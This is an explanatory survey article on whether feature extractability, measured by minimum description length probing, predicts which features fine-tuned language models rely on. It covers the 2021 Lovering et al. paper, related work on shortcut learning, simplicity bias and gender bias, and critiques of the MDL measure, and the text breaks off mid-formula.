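# Feature extractability as a predictor of feature reliance: the influence of Charles Lovering and colleagues' 2021 claim

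## What the 2021 paper claimed and how it tested the claim

Language models learn in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, engineers train the network further on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. Those examples often fit more than one rule. If most of the sentence pairs labelled "contradiction" contain the word "not", a model can do well on them either by comparing what the sentences mean or by looking for "not", but looking for "not" fails on new data where the word no longer goes with the label. Learning a rule that fails in this way is called shortcut learning.

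Feature extractability is one proposed predictor of which rule a model will learn. A feature is a property that an input either has or lacks, such as containing a negation word. Its extractability is how easily a classifier can decode it from the model's representations, the lists of numbers into which the model converts text. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Charles Lovering, Rohan Jha, Tal Linzen and Ellie Pavlick argued that a fine-tuned model tends to rely on the features that were easiest to extract after pre-training, even when a feature that is harder to extract predicts the label better.

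### The puzzle

The claim arose from a conflict between two bodies of research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and other models of the period. In one, researchers trained classifiers, called probes, to predict features from a model's representations. They found a great deal of grammatical information in BERT, and their probes could identify who did what to whom in a sentence with more than 90% accuracy.

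Other researchers tested behaviour after fine-tuning and got much less impressive results. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence entails another. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. The researchers then tried it on HANS, a test set they had built, which includes pairs such as "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first does not entail the second. On pairs with this kind of lexical overlap, BERT was right 95% of the time when the answer was entailment but only 16% of the time when it was not, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On two narrower kinds of overlap, it got 4% and 16% of the non-entailing pairs right.

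Ordinary fine-tuning still produces this failure. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT averaged 9.5% on the non-entailing overlap pairs across three training runs. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports a common shortcut pattern in eight large language models on unseen items with altered inputs.

The training data do not fully explain the result. About 90% of the MNLI training examples with lexical overlap had the label "entailment", so overlap usually predicted the label, but the other 10% were evidence against relying on it. BERT was also capable of the task, since its accuracy on HANS rose to 100% when McCoy and colleagues added examples of all 30 HANS categories to the training data. In *You can lead a horse to water*, a talk given in Gothenburg, Pavlick (2020) called the probing and behavioural results "seemingly contradictory". The puzzle is why a model would use the worse feature when its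 representations contain the better one and the training data favour it.

### The hypothesis

To study the question, Lovering and colleagues stripped it down to a task with two possible labels, 1 and 0, and two features. The target feature (t) always determines the correct label. The spurious feature (s) goes with the label in most of the training data but need not do so elsewhere. Every example then falls into one of four groups, or partitions:

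| Partition | Target feature | Spurious feature | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | present | present | 1 |
| neither | absent | absent | 0 |
| s-only | absent | present | 0 |
| t-only | present | absent | 1 |

Either feature gives the right answer on "both" and "neither" examples, so only s-only and t-only examples distinguish between the features. Lovering and colleagues varied the number of s-only examples in the training data and left out t-only examples, reasoning that real datasets nearly always contain some shortcut. The non-entailing pairs in HANS are s-only examples because they have the overlap without the entailment.

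The s-only rate is the share of s-only examples in the training data, and it measures the evidence against relying on the spurious feature. A model that still relies on that feature will make many errors on s-only test examples, so its error rate on them shows how much it relies on the feature.

Lovering and colleagues hypothesized that the s-only rate and relative extractability together predict feature reliance. Relative extractability compares how hard the target and spurious features are to decode. The easier the target feature is to decode relative to the spurious one, the fewer s-only examples the model should need before it relies on the target.

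### Measuring extractability in bits

Testing this requires a measure of how easily a feature can be extracted. Probe accuracy is a poor candidate, because a powerful probe can reach high accuracy on almost anything. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on the lowest layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict either parts of speech or tags assigned to words at random. The probes scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encoded random tags better than parts of speech.

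Voita and Titov proposed measuring the minimum description length (MDL) instead, which is the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the representations. The real tags took 173 kilobits to transmit and the random tags took 302. MDL reflects both how well the probe finally performs and how much effort is needed to reach that performance.

In their online code, which Lovering and colleagues adopted, Alice has the representations and the labels, and Bob has only the representations. They agree in advance on a type of classifier and how to train it.

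1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block with no compression. A label with two equally likely values costs one bit.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same classifier on that block. Alice uses its predictions to compress the labels of the next block. A label costs little if the classifier gave it a high probability and a lot if the classifier gave it a low one.
3. They retrain on everything sent so far, Alice sends another block, and so on to the end of the dataset.

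The description length is the sum of these costs:

MDL = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1, given their representations)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier trained on the first i blocks assigns to the labels of the next block. If a classifier learns the feature from a few examples, nearly all the later blocks add little to the total. The total is therefore closely related to the area under the classifier's learning curve.

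An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose Alice has 1,000 labels, half of them 1 and half 0, and sends them in four blocks.

| Block | Labels | Easy feature: bits per label | Easy feature: cost | Hard feature: bits per label | Hard feature: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.6 | 360 |
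| Total | 1,000 | | 220 | | 740 |

Relative extractability is MDL(s) divided by MDL(t). If the easy feature is the spurious one, the ratio is 220/740, or about 0.30, and the hypothesis predicts that the model will need many s-only examples before it stops relying on s. If the easy feature is the target, the ratio is about 3.4, and the model should need few or no s-only examples.

Unlike Voita and Titov, who froze the language model and trained only the probe, Lovering and colleagues updated all the network's parameters as it learned to detect the feature. Their MDL is therefore closer to a measure of how quickly the whole model learns a feature than of how easily a probe can detect the feature in its representations. Later critics objected both to MDL and to this way of computing it.

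### The synthetic experiment and its forerunner

Three of the four authors had already tested part of the idea on artificial data in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020). They studied what happens when counterexamples are added to the training data to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. They suspected that the model would unlearn the shortcut without learning the intended feature in its place.

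Their task used sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, and the target feature was one of four patterns of varying difficulty. They trained 1,191 small networks with different numbers of s-only and t-only examples. The results partly supported the suspicion. Adding s-only examples made the networks better at s-only test cases but had no significant effect on t-only cases, where a network must recognise the target without the spurious feature. Adding a small number of s-only examples, up to about 1% of the training data, often moved a network from one rule based on the spurious feature to another.

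The networks' use of the target depended heavily on how hard it was to extract. When the target was "the sequence contains a 1", the networks learned it even with 10,000 "both" examples for every s-only example. When the target was "two adjacent numbers are equal", they stopped following the spurious feature once the two kinds of example were equally common, but still made little use of the target.

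The 2021 paper kept the task and the four patterns, but also varied the proportion of s-only examples. Lovering and colleagues started with 200,000 sequences, half "both" and half "neither", and replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them with s-only examples. The classifier was a one-layer LSTM with no pre-training. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. They tested the classifier on 1,000 examples from each of the four partitions.

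The target "contains a 1" was about as easy to extract as the spurious feature, with a ratio of 1.26, and the network made no errors once the s-only rate reached 0.1%, or 200 examples in 200,000. The other targets, "the sequence begins with a duplicate", "two adjacent numbers are equal" and "the first number equals the last", had ratios between 0.001 and 0.002. The network failed on the last of these even when s-only examples made up a large part of the training data.

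This fits the hypothesis but only weakly supports a graded relationship. One target is easy and three are extremely hard, with none in between, and Lovering and colleagues wrote that more features with wider variation would have made the result more solid. The measure also gave odd results for hard targets. The labels for "the first number equals the last" took 398 kilobits to send, when sending 200,000 labels uncompressed would have taken 200. Lovering and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because classifiers trained on the tiny early blocks made confident wrong predictions about the blocks that followed.

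### The experiment on language models

The language experiment covered more of the range. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and generated the sentences from templates so that they could control which features appeared. The target feature was always obedience to a rule of syntax:

- **Subject-verb agreement.** "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, and with "wounds" it is not. One spurious feature was that the noun just before the verb is singular, as "lawyer" is in both versions.
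- **Negative polarity items**, words such as "ever" that need a suitable context, usually a negative one. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, although it contains a negation word, which was the spurious feature.
- **Filler-gap dependencies**, in which a word such as "what" stands in for a missing object. "I knew what he recognized yesterday" is grammatical, and "I knew what he recognized someone yesterday" is not. Here a spurious feature was that the main verb is in the past tense.

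Other spurious features included sentence length and the presence of particular words. Lovering and colleagues tested 20 pairs of a target and a spurious feature in all. For each pair they began with 2,000 examples, half "both" and half "neither", added s-only examples at the same seven rates, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

They used five models: BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2, and an LSTM that started from GloVe word vectors, a pre-trained list of word meanings that takes no account of context. The first four were standard pre-trained models when the paper appeared, and all are tiny by the standards of 2026. (The later test on reinforcement learning used a quite different kind of system.)

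T-only sentences are hard to write and sometimes impossible. A correct sentence with "ever" needs some trigger that licenses the word, and a model can memorise the triggers. So Lovering and colleagues estimated MDL(t) by training a classifier to separate "both" examples from s-only ones, which differ only in the target feature. On the synthetic data, where they could also compare t-only with "neither", the two methods ranked the four targets in the same order, but the figures were not always close. For the hardest target, one method gave 398 kilobits and the other 607.

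For subject-verb agreement in BERT, the ratio depended heavily on the spurious feature. In one dataset, detecting whether the verb agreed with its subject took 113 bits and detecting whether it agreed with the nearest noun took 305, a ratio of 2.7, so the target feature was easier to extract. In another, where the spurious feature was an opening word such as "often", the target took 150 bits and the spurious feature took 12, a ratio of 0.08, so the target was much harder to extract.

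The fine-tuned models behaved broadly as the hypothesis predicts. They tended to solve the task correctly without any s-only training examples when the target feature was easier to extract, even though the training data then provided no way to distinguish the two features. When the target was much harder to extract, they kept making errors on s-only cases until such examples were common in training.

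In an earlier version of the paper, Lovering and colleagues summarized this by finding, for each pair, the lowest s-only rate at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99. The F-score measures classification performance and has a maximum of 1. They then correlated this rate with extractability across the pairs using Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and ranges from −1 to 1. A negative correlation with relative extractability means that the model tended to need less evidence when the target was relatively easy to extract.

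| Model | Relative extractability, MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

Relative extractability predicts the outcome better than either feature's MDL alone for every model, but often only slightly. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the spurious feature's MDL alone predicts the outcome almost as well. The improvement is largest for T5.

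The final version of the paper reports different numbers, which are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Lovering and colleagues correlated relative extractability with the F-score averaged over all s-only rates and partitions, a measure they considered easier to understand. A higher F-score is better, so the expected correlation is now positive. They also dropped any pair for which a model could not detect both features in isolation with at least 90% accuracy. The correlations were 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2, 0.57 for T5 and 0.14 for the GloVe LSTM, which learned only 11 of the 20 pairs.

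Some results in the final version weaken the case for the ratio in particular. For T5, MDL(t) alone had a correlation of −0.91 with the average F-score, far stronger than the ratio's 0.57, which is the reverse of what the earlier version found. When Lovering and colleagues recomputed the old measure on the reduced set of pairs, GPT-2's correlation fell to −0.29 and was no longer significant, while BERT's hardly changed, at −0.79. Subtracting MDL(t) from MDL(s) often worked better than dividing, with a correlation of 0.96 for BERT. The results strongly support the claim that the extractability of the two features predicts which one these models follow, but there is weaker evidence that the ratio is the right way to combine them.

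### What the authors concluded

The first of the paper's two main conclusions was about probes. Researchers had mostly used probes to test whether a representation encodes a feature at all, without a clear idea of how much encoding was enough. Lovering and colleagues proposed that a feature is sufficiently encoded when it is as available to the model as surface features of the text, such as which words occur. On this view, a probe measures a model's inductive bias, its tendency to learn one rule rather than another when the data fit both. This would explain why BERT failed on HANS even though its representations encoded the grammar, because word overlap was easier to extract.

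Engineers generally value fine-tuning because it lets a model learn new features for a task, but the paper also concluded that fine-tuning may not get a model to use the feature it needs if pre-training has not made that feature extractable enough. The four transformer models could learn nearly all of the features in isolation, but they could fail to use a hard feature when an easy one was also present.

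When Lovering and colleagues wrote about a model's "use" of a feature, they meant only that its predictions were consistent with that feature, and they added that "we are not making a causal argument". They also did not show that extractability causes reliance, because the features they compared differed in other ways too. A direct test would change one feature's extractability before fine-tuning and measure whether the model's reliance on it changes. They suggested doing this with an intermediate round of training, for example on parsing, which might make syntactic features easier to extract, but they did not run the experiment.

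## The case for the claim: shortcut learning, simplicity bias and gender bias

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) uses the 2021 paper's notion of extractability to test whether the same bias appears when a reward drives the fine-tuning. It also describes a finding from *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), which cites the 2021 paper too. That study concerns in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, tended to treat the labels in such examples as marking sentiment rather than topic. This shows that the model preferred sentiment, but not that sentiment was easier to extract.

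Most of the evidence for the general idea comes from researchers who reached it without the 2021 paper, so it doesn't show whether the paper was influential. As evidence for the claim, it has one advantage over a replication because most of it uses different models and measures from the original.

### Decodability before training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested a version of the idea on networks without pre-training. They generated images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and passed them through randomly initialised versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers. Even an untrained network's representations carry some information about the image. A linear decoder, a very simple kind of probe, recovered colour most accurately, then shape, then texture.

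They then trained the networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. In networks trained on colour and shape, colour was much easier to decode than shape after training. In those trained on shape and texture, shape was easier to decode than texture. The order before training therefore predicted the order afterwards in both architectures. In AlexNet, the less favoured feature sometimes became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network. Three features supply only one ranking, so this is weak evidence for a general predictor.

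Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would favour an easy feature over a more reliable one. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. Half the string carried a feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a feature that a single linear layer cannot extract, because it requires an XOR computation, which depends on whether values differ. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the network on data in which the other was uninformative. The network already favoured the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

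The decoders reliably recovered the hard feature only when the network was using it. A probe applied after training may therefore reflect which feature the network came to rely on, so only a measurement taken before training can count as a prediction.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) examined pre-trained models, using RoBERTa. Its experiments first checked that a model could learn a given linguistic feature. They then fine-tuned the model on sentences that fitted both a linguistic rule and a surface rule, such as "the" coming before "a". The paper concludes that pre-training can teach a model to prefer the linguistic rule, but only with a lot of data. It also distinguishes between learning to extract a feature and learning to prefer it. That distinction is compatible with the 2021 claim, which concerns how easily a model can extract a feature and not just whether it can.

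### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from its inputs. Ordinary datasets mix the two together. They cite McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's 2019 work on HANS but not Lovering and colleagues' 2021 paper, so theirs is parallel work.

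They generated data with two features, a "core" feature and a less predictive "shortcut". Each example starts with a label y, which is +1 or −1. The procedure then draws two numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the shortcut, from bell curves centred on yμ_c and yμ_s. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and the feature's predictivity is the probability that the guess is right. A larger μ means a more predictive feature. Finally, the procedure multiplies each number by an amplification α and a random direction w in a space of 100 dimensions, and adds the results:

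x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

The network receives only x as input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of x without making it more predictive of the label, so the researchers could vary availability and predictivity separately.

The core feature was right 90% of the time, unlike the target feature in the 2021 experiments, which was always right. Because neither feature is perfect, the best possible classifier may use both, and some reliance on the shortcut is no mistake. Hermann and colleagues therefore scored each classifier by how much more closely its decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature, and compared the network with a statistically optimal classifier:

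shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. They also favoured a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, this bias grew as the researchers added layers. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one. The researchers also made the core feature less available by passing it through extra nonlinear layers before the network received it, and the network again favoured the shortcut.

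A mathematical argument explains why linear networks escape. A very wide two-layer network behaves approximately like kernel regression, which predicts an input's label from its similarity to the training inputs. The kernel is the similarity function, and it depends on the architecture. Mathematicians can break a kernel down into basic functions φᵢ, called eigenfunctions, and the learned function is then a weighted mix of them:

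f(x) = ½ Σᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(Aμ)

Here μ contains the centres of the two features and A their amplifications. If B rescales the features, the weights change from φᵢ(Aμ) to φᵢ(BAμ). A linear network has only one eigenfunction with nonzero weight, so a small rescaling multiplies the whole function by a constant without changing its shape. A network of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, has two such eigenfunctions, so rescaling a feature changes the proportions in which they are mixed and therefore the shape of the function.

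Hermann and colleagues compared how sensitive that shape is to the scale of each feature. In the ReLU network, the shortcut has more influence than the core feature when

α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c

Amplification can therefore make up for poor predictivity. If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, their values of μ are about 1.28 and 1.04, and the shortcut has more influence once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the core feature's. For a shortcut that is right 60% of the time, the threshold is about five times the core feature's amplification. The proof assumes a wide two-layer network and tightly clustered data, and it approximates the ReLU kernel with a quadratic. The two features' influence also differs only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

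The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. The network relied more on the circle's colour when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even when that colour was less predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying birds shown on land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. The effect also appeared in networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

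In these experiments, Hermann and colleagues ran part of the causal test that Lovering and colleagues did not. They changed how available a feature was, and reliance on it changed too. But they did this by altering the inputs, whereas the 2021 claim is about what pre-training makes easy to extract from a model's representations.

Their treatment of natural images is also somewhat circular. They define availability as whatever makes a model use a feature more than the feature's statistics warrant, so when a network over-relied on the background, they concluded that the background must be more available. That is a reasonable explanation after the fact, but a forecast would need a measure of availability that does not depend on how the network ends up behaving.

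### Simplicity bias, and how general it is

Many researchers explain such results by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple predictive features before, or instead of, complex ones. The explanation fits Hermann and Lampinen's strings well, since a linear rule is simpler than XOR. It could also explain the 2021 result. Agreement between a subject and a distant verb is a complicated function of the words in a sentence, but it may be a simple function of BERT's representations if BERT learned to compute most of it during pre-training. Extractability would then be a feature's simplicity relative to the representations that fine-tuning starts from.

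Simplicity is only one of the things that make a feature available, though. In the amplification experiments, both features were linear in the input, and so equally simple in that sense, but the network relied more on the one with the larger scale.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, traced much of the bias to the activation function rather than to neural networks as such. The activation function is the nonlinear operation that each unit applies to its input, and ReLU is the most familiar example. They searched for activation functions with an algorithm instead of choosing one by hand. An inner loop trained a network from random parameters with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on validation data.

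To test shortcut learning, Teney and colleagues built images from two tiles, a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small photograph of an object from CIFAR-10. Both tiles predicted the label in training. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digits, and its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then searched for two new activation functions, one using validation data in which only the digit predicted the label and the other using data in which only the photograph did. Each function shifted the trained network's reliance towards the corresponding tile.

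Even with the change, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous photographs, and with enough training the network still came to rely mainly on the simple features. The search also needed validation data that revealed which feature the researchers wanted, which an engineer facing an unknown shortcut would not have. But the result shows that ease of extraction depends on both the feature and the network, so a ranking of features that holds for one architecture may fail for another. This does not undermine the 2021 method, which measured extractability separately in each model.

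Which features a model relies on also depends on how it learns. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used in-context learning and fine-tuning to teach Llama3-8B and other models to classify pairs of numbers. The two methods reached similar accuracy in Llama3-8B, but in-context learning was more biased towards rules such as "which number is larger?". Both methods started from the same pre-trained model, so a measure of that model's representations cannot by itself explain the difference.

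### Gender bias

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) is the independent work closest in method to the 2021 paper. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov used MDL probes to measure how easily gender could be extracted from a model, and compared the result with the gender bias in the model's decisions. Like Lovering and colleagues, they took the probing method from Voita and Titov, but they did not cite the 2021 paper.

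They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict a person's occupation from a short biography and, as a separate task, to work out which expressions in a text refer to the same person (coreference resolution). In "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy", a biased system may link "she" to the secretary because of a stereotype. For each task, they trained some models on the original data and others on data altered to reduce bias. They expressed extractability as compression, which rises as MDL falls, so higher compression means that gender is easier to extract.

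In coreference, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap between accuracy on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences (R² = 0.821). For the five other measures that summed bias across occupations and showed the clearest link to compression, R² was between 0.817 and 0.844. R² was at most 0.223 for measures of whether the bias followed the share of women in each occupation. In the biography task, R² ranged from 0.001 to 0.353 across nine measures of bias.

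The difference may be partly due to what the probes detected. In coreference, the probe had to predict the stereotypical gender of an occupation from the word for it, which is very close to the bias being tested. In the biographies, it had to predict the gender of the person described, and a model can encode that information without using it to predict the person's occupation.

In a follow-up experiment more relevant to the 2021 claim, Orgad and colleagues froze each fine-tuned language model and retrained only its final classification layer on the original, biased data. The table shows some of the results for biographies. Bias here is the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the model recognises women than men in that occupation.

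| Data used to fine-tune the model | Compression of gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled to balance the genders | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled to balance the genders | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling, which discards examples until each occupation has equal numbers of men and women, seemed to have removed more than half the bias. But gender remained nearly as easy to extract as before, and most of the bias returned once the final layer was retrained on biased data. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. Across all the biography models, R² between compression and bias was higher after retraining on eight of the nine measures, reaching 0.567 on one. As in the 2021 hypothesis, the representations existed before the new training,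 and extractability partly predicted the bias that followed.

It was still a weaker test than the one Lovering and colleagues ran. The researchers measured the extractability of gender but not of the features a model ought to use, so they could not assess relative extractability. They also measured gender's extractability after the first round of fine-tuning, which could have changed both the representations and the bias.

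The other independent studies did not use MDL. Hermann and Lampinen used decoder accuracy, the kind of score that was higher for random tags than for real parts of speech in Voita and Titov's test. Hermann and colleagues set availability through the design of their data. These experiments extend the 2021 idea to image classifiers and networks without pre-training, and give it causal support that the original correlations could not. They do not show whether MDL(s)/MDL(t), computed before training, predicts well which feature a model will rely on.

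## Doubts about extractability and about MDL probing as its measure

There are two separate doubts about this evidence. A model may encode a feature in an easily extracted form without relying on it, and MDL may be a poor measure of how easy extraction is.

### Features that a model encodes but does not follow

Extractability and reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and two similar datasets, using several methods meant to stop it from relying on shortcuts. One shortcut was to answer "entailment" whenever the second sentence appears word for word in the first. This gives the wrong answer for "the judge near the lawyer laughed", which contains "the lawyer laughed" but does not entail it.

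The most effective method pairs BERT with a weaker model that tends to learn only the shortcut. Each training example then gets the weight

(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the weaker model gives to the correct label and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if p is 0.9 and a weight of 0.81 if p is 0.1. BERT therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails. Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes to detect the shortcut in the resulting representations. The table shows their results for MNLI, with accuracy measured on HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

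| Training of BERT | Compression of the shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Reweighting, using a model that sees only word-overlap features | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Reweighting, using a small BERT trained beforehand | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Reweighting, using a small BERT trained at the same time | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The shortcut was easiest to extract from the models that followed it least. Raising γ from 1 to 4 also made the shortcut easier to extract, but barely changed the extractability of nine general linguistic properties, such as tense. Gains in robustness correlated positively with gains in compression in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut (0.29 to 0.76) and negatively in the other (−0.26). Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. There were also exceptions on SNLI, another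 entailment dataset, where two methods improved accuracy on the hard overlap pairs but made overlap slightly harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did.

These results do not contradict the 2021 claim, because Mendelson and Belinkov probed the models after fine-tuning and the claim concerns extractability before it. Every fine-tuned model in the table started from the same BERT, in which the shortcut had a compression of 1.9. The models differed in the weight given to examples that count against the shortcut, and increasing that weight is much like raising the s-only rate. The 2021 hypothesis predicts that reliance should then fall, as it did. But the results show that probing a fine-tuned model is a bad way to tell what it relies on. This may be because a model has to represent where a shortcut applies in order to treat those cases differently.

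*MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) builds directly on the 2021 paper. The researchers trained 25 retrievers, systems that find documents relevant to a query, in this case by converting both into vectors and ranking the documents by how well the vectors match. Each retriever started from a copy of BERT with a different random seed. The researchers used MDL probes to measure how easily a person's gender and occupation could be extracted from biographies. Both were easier to extract from the retrievers than from BERT, but gender was easier to extract than occupation by a smaller margin. Citing Lovering and colleagues, the researchers inferred that the retrievers should be slightly less likely to use gender as a shortcut, though they had no test set that could check this directly.

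Extractability did not track performance on two large collections of search queries. Retrievers from which gender was easier to extract performed better on a subset of queries about men and women, but not on neutral queries. When the researchers removed gender from the vectors with a linear projection, performance fell by about 5 points on the gendered queries and did not change on the neutral ones, so the retrievers had used gender where a query called for it.

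The gap in performance between queries about men and queries about women stayed the same after the removal. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that this bias came from the queries or the document collection, unlike the bias that Orgad and colleagues had linked to extractable gender. A linear projection may leave some nonlinear trace of gender, but compression had fallen to 1.4, where 1 means that the probe detects no gender information. So extractability predicts little when the feature is not useful for the task, and bias in the results can come from somewhere other than the representation. Neither finding applies to the 2021 experiments, which were designed so that both features correlated with the label.

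In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition between features. They trained networks to compute several independent features of an input and give each through a separate output, so that every feature mattered equally. In one experiment, the input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. Learning the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

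The hard feature was no less important to the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues could flip its answers about either feature by shifting the representation in the corresponding direction, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift. The bias towards easy features had exceptions. ResNets trained on images of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. With moderate dropout, which disables random units during training, some common training algorithms produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

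In a further experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. How strongly a network represented a feature therefore helped predict what a new classifier would learn, even though it was a poor guide to the feature's role in the original network. This supports the general idea behind the 2021 claim but does not validate its measure, because strength here was measured by variance rather than MDL.

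### Dataset size and the choice of probe

MDL adds up a classifier's losses as its training data grow, so the total depends on how much data there is. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that the amount of data can change which of two representations scores better. In their example, each input is a string of random zeros and ones, and the label is whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw string.

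Suppose the string has 100 digits and the noisy copy is wrong 10% of the time. With the noisy copy, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode from the start, however much data the classifier sees. With the raw string, an ideal learner needs about 100 bits, one for each independent example it uses to work out the rule, and none afterwards. The first 50 labels therefore take about 23 bits with the noisy copy and about 50 with the raw string, but the first 1,000 take about 469 and 100, which reverses the ranking.

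Whitney and colleagues proposed two measures that require the researcher to decide first what loss, ε, counts as solving the task. The ε sample complexity is the number of examples a classifier needs to reach that loss. Surplus description length (SDL) adds up only the loss above it:

SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

Here L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples. Once the classifier's loss stays below ε, adding data changes neither measure. If the loss never falls below ε, the researcher learns that the data are insufficient, whereas MDL would still have produced a ranking.

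This objection weakens the 2021 results only to a limited extent. The features were exact functions of the input, and the transformers could learn nearly all of them in isolation, so the transformers' losses should approach zero and MDL should level off as the dataset grows. But dataset size still affects the ratio. In the invented four-block example given earlier, the ratio is 0.75 after two blocks and 0.30 after four. The published correlations depend on how feature pairs rank on this ratio, and those rankings could change with dataset size if some learning curves cross.

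In the earlier version of their paper, Lovering and colleagues repeated the analysis with a related measure, the area under the validation loss curve. The correlation between relative extractability and the s-only rate a model needed was −0.81 for T5, −0.72 for RoBERTa, −0.64 for BERT and −0.56 for GPT-2. For these models, the relationship therefore does not depend on using MDL, but its strength varies with the measure. BERT's correlation, for example, was −0.82 with MDL. For the GloVe LSTM, the correlation disappeared, going from −0.58 with MDL to 0.02.

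Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, also made the amount of data central, but their target was a different approach to probing. It treats a probe as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a sentence cannot add information to it, so by this standard BERT's representations can never reveal more about grammar than the raw text does. Pimentel and Cotterell instead measured the information available to a learner that has seen N examples:

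I(N) = H(label after N examples) − H(label given the representation, after N examples)

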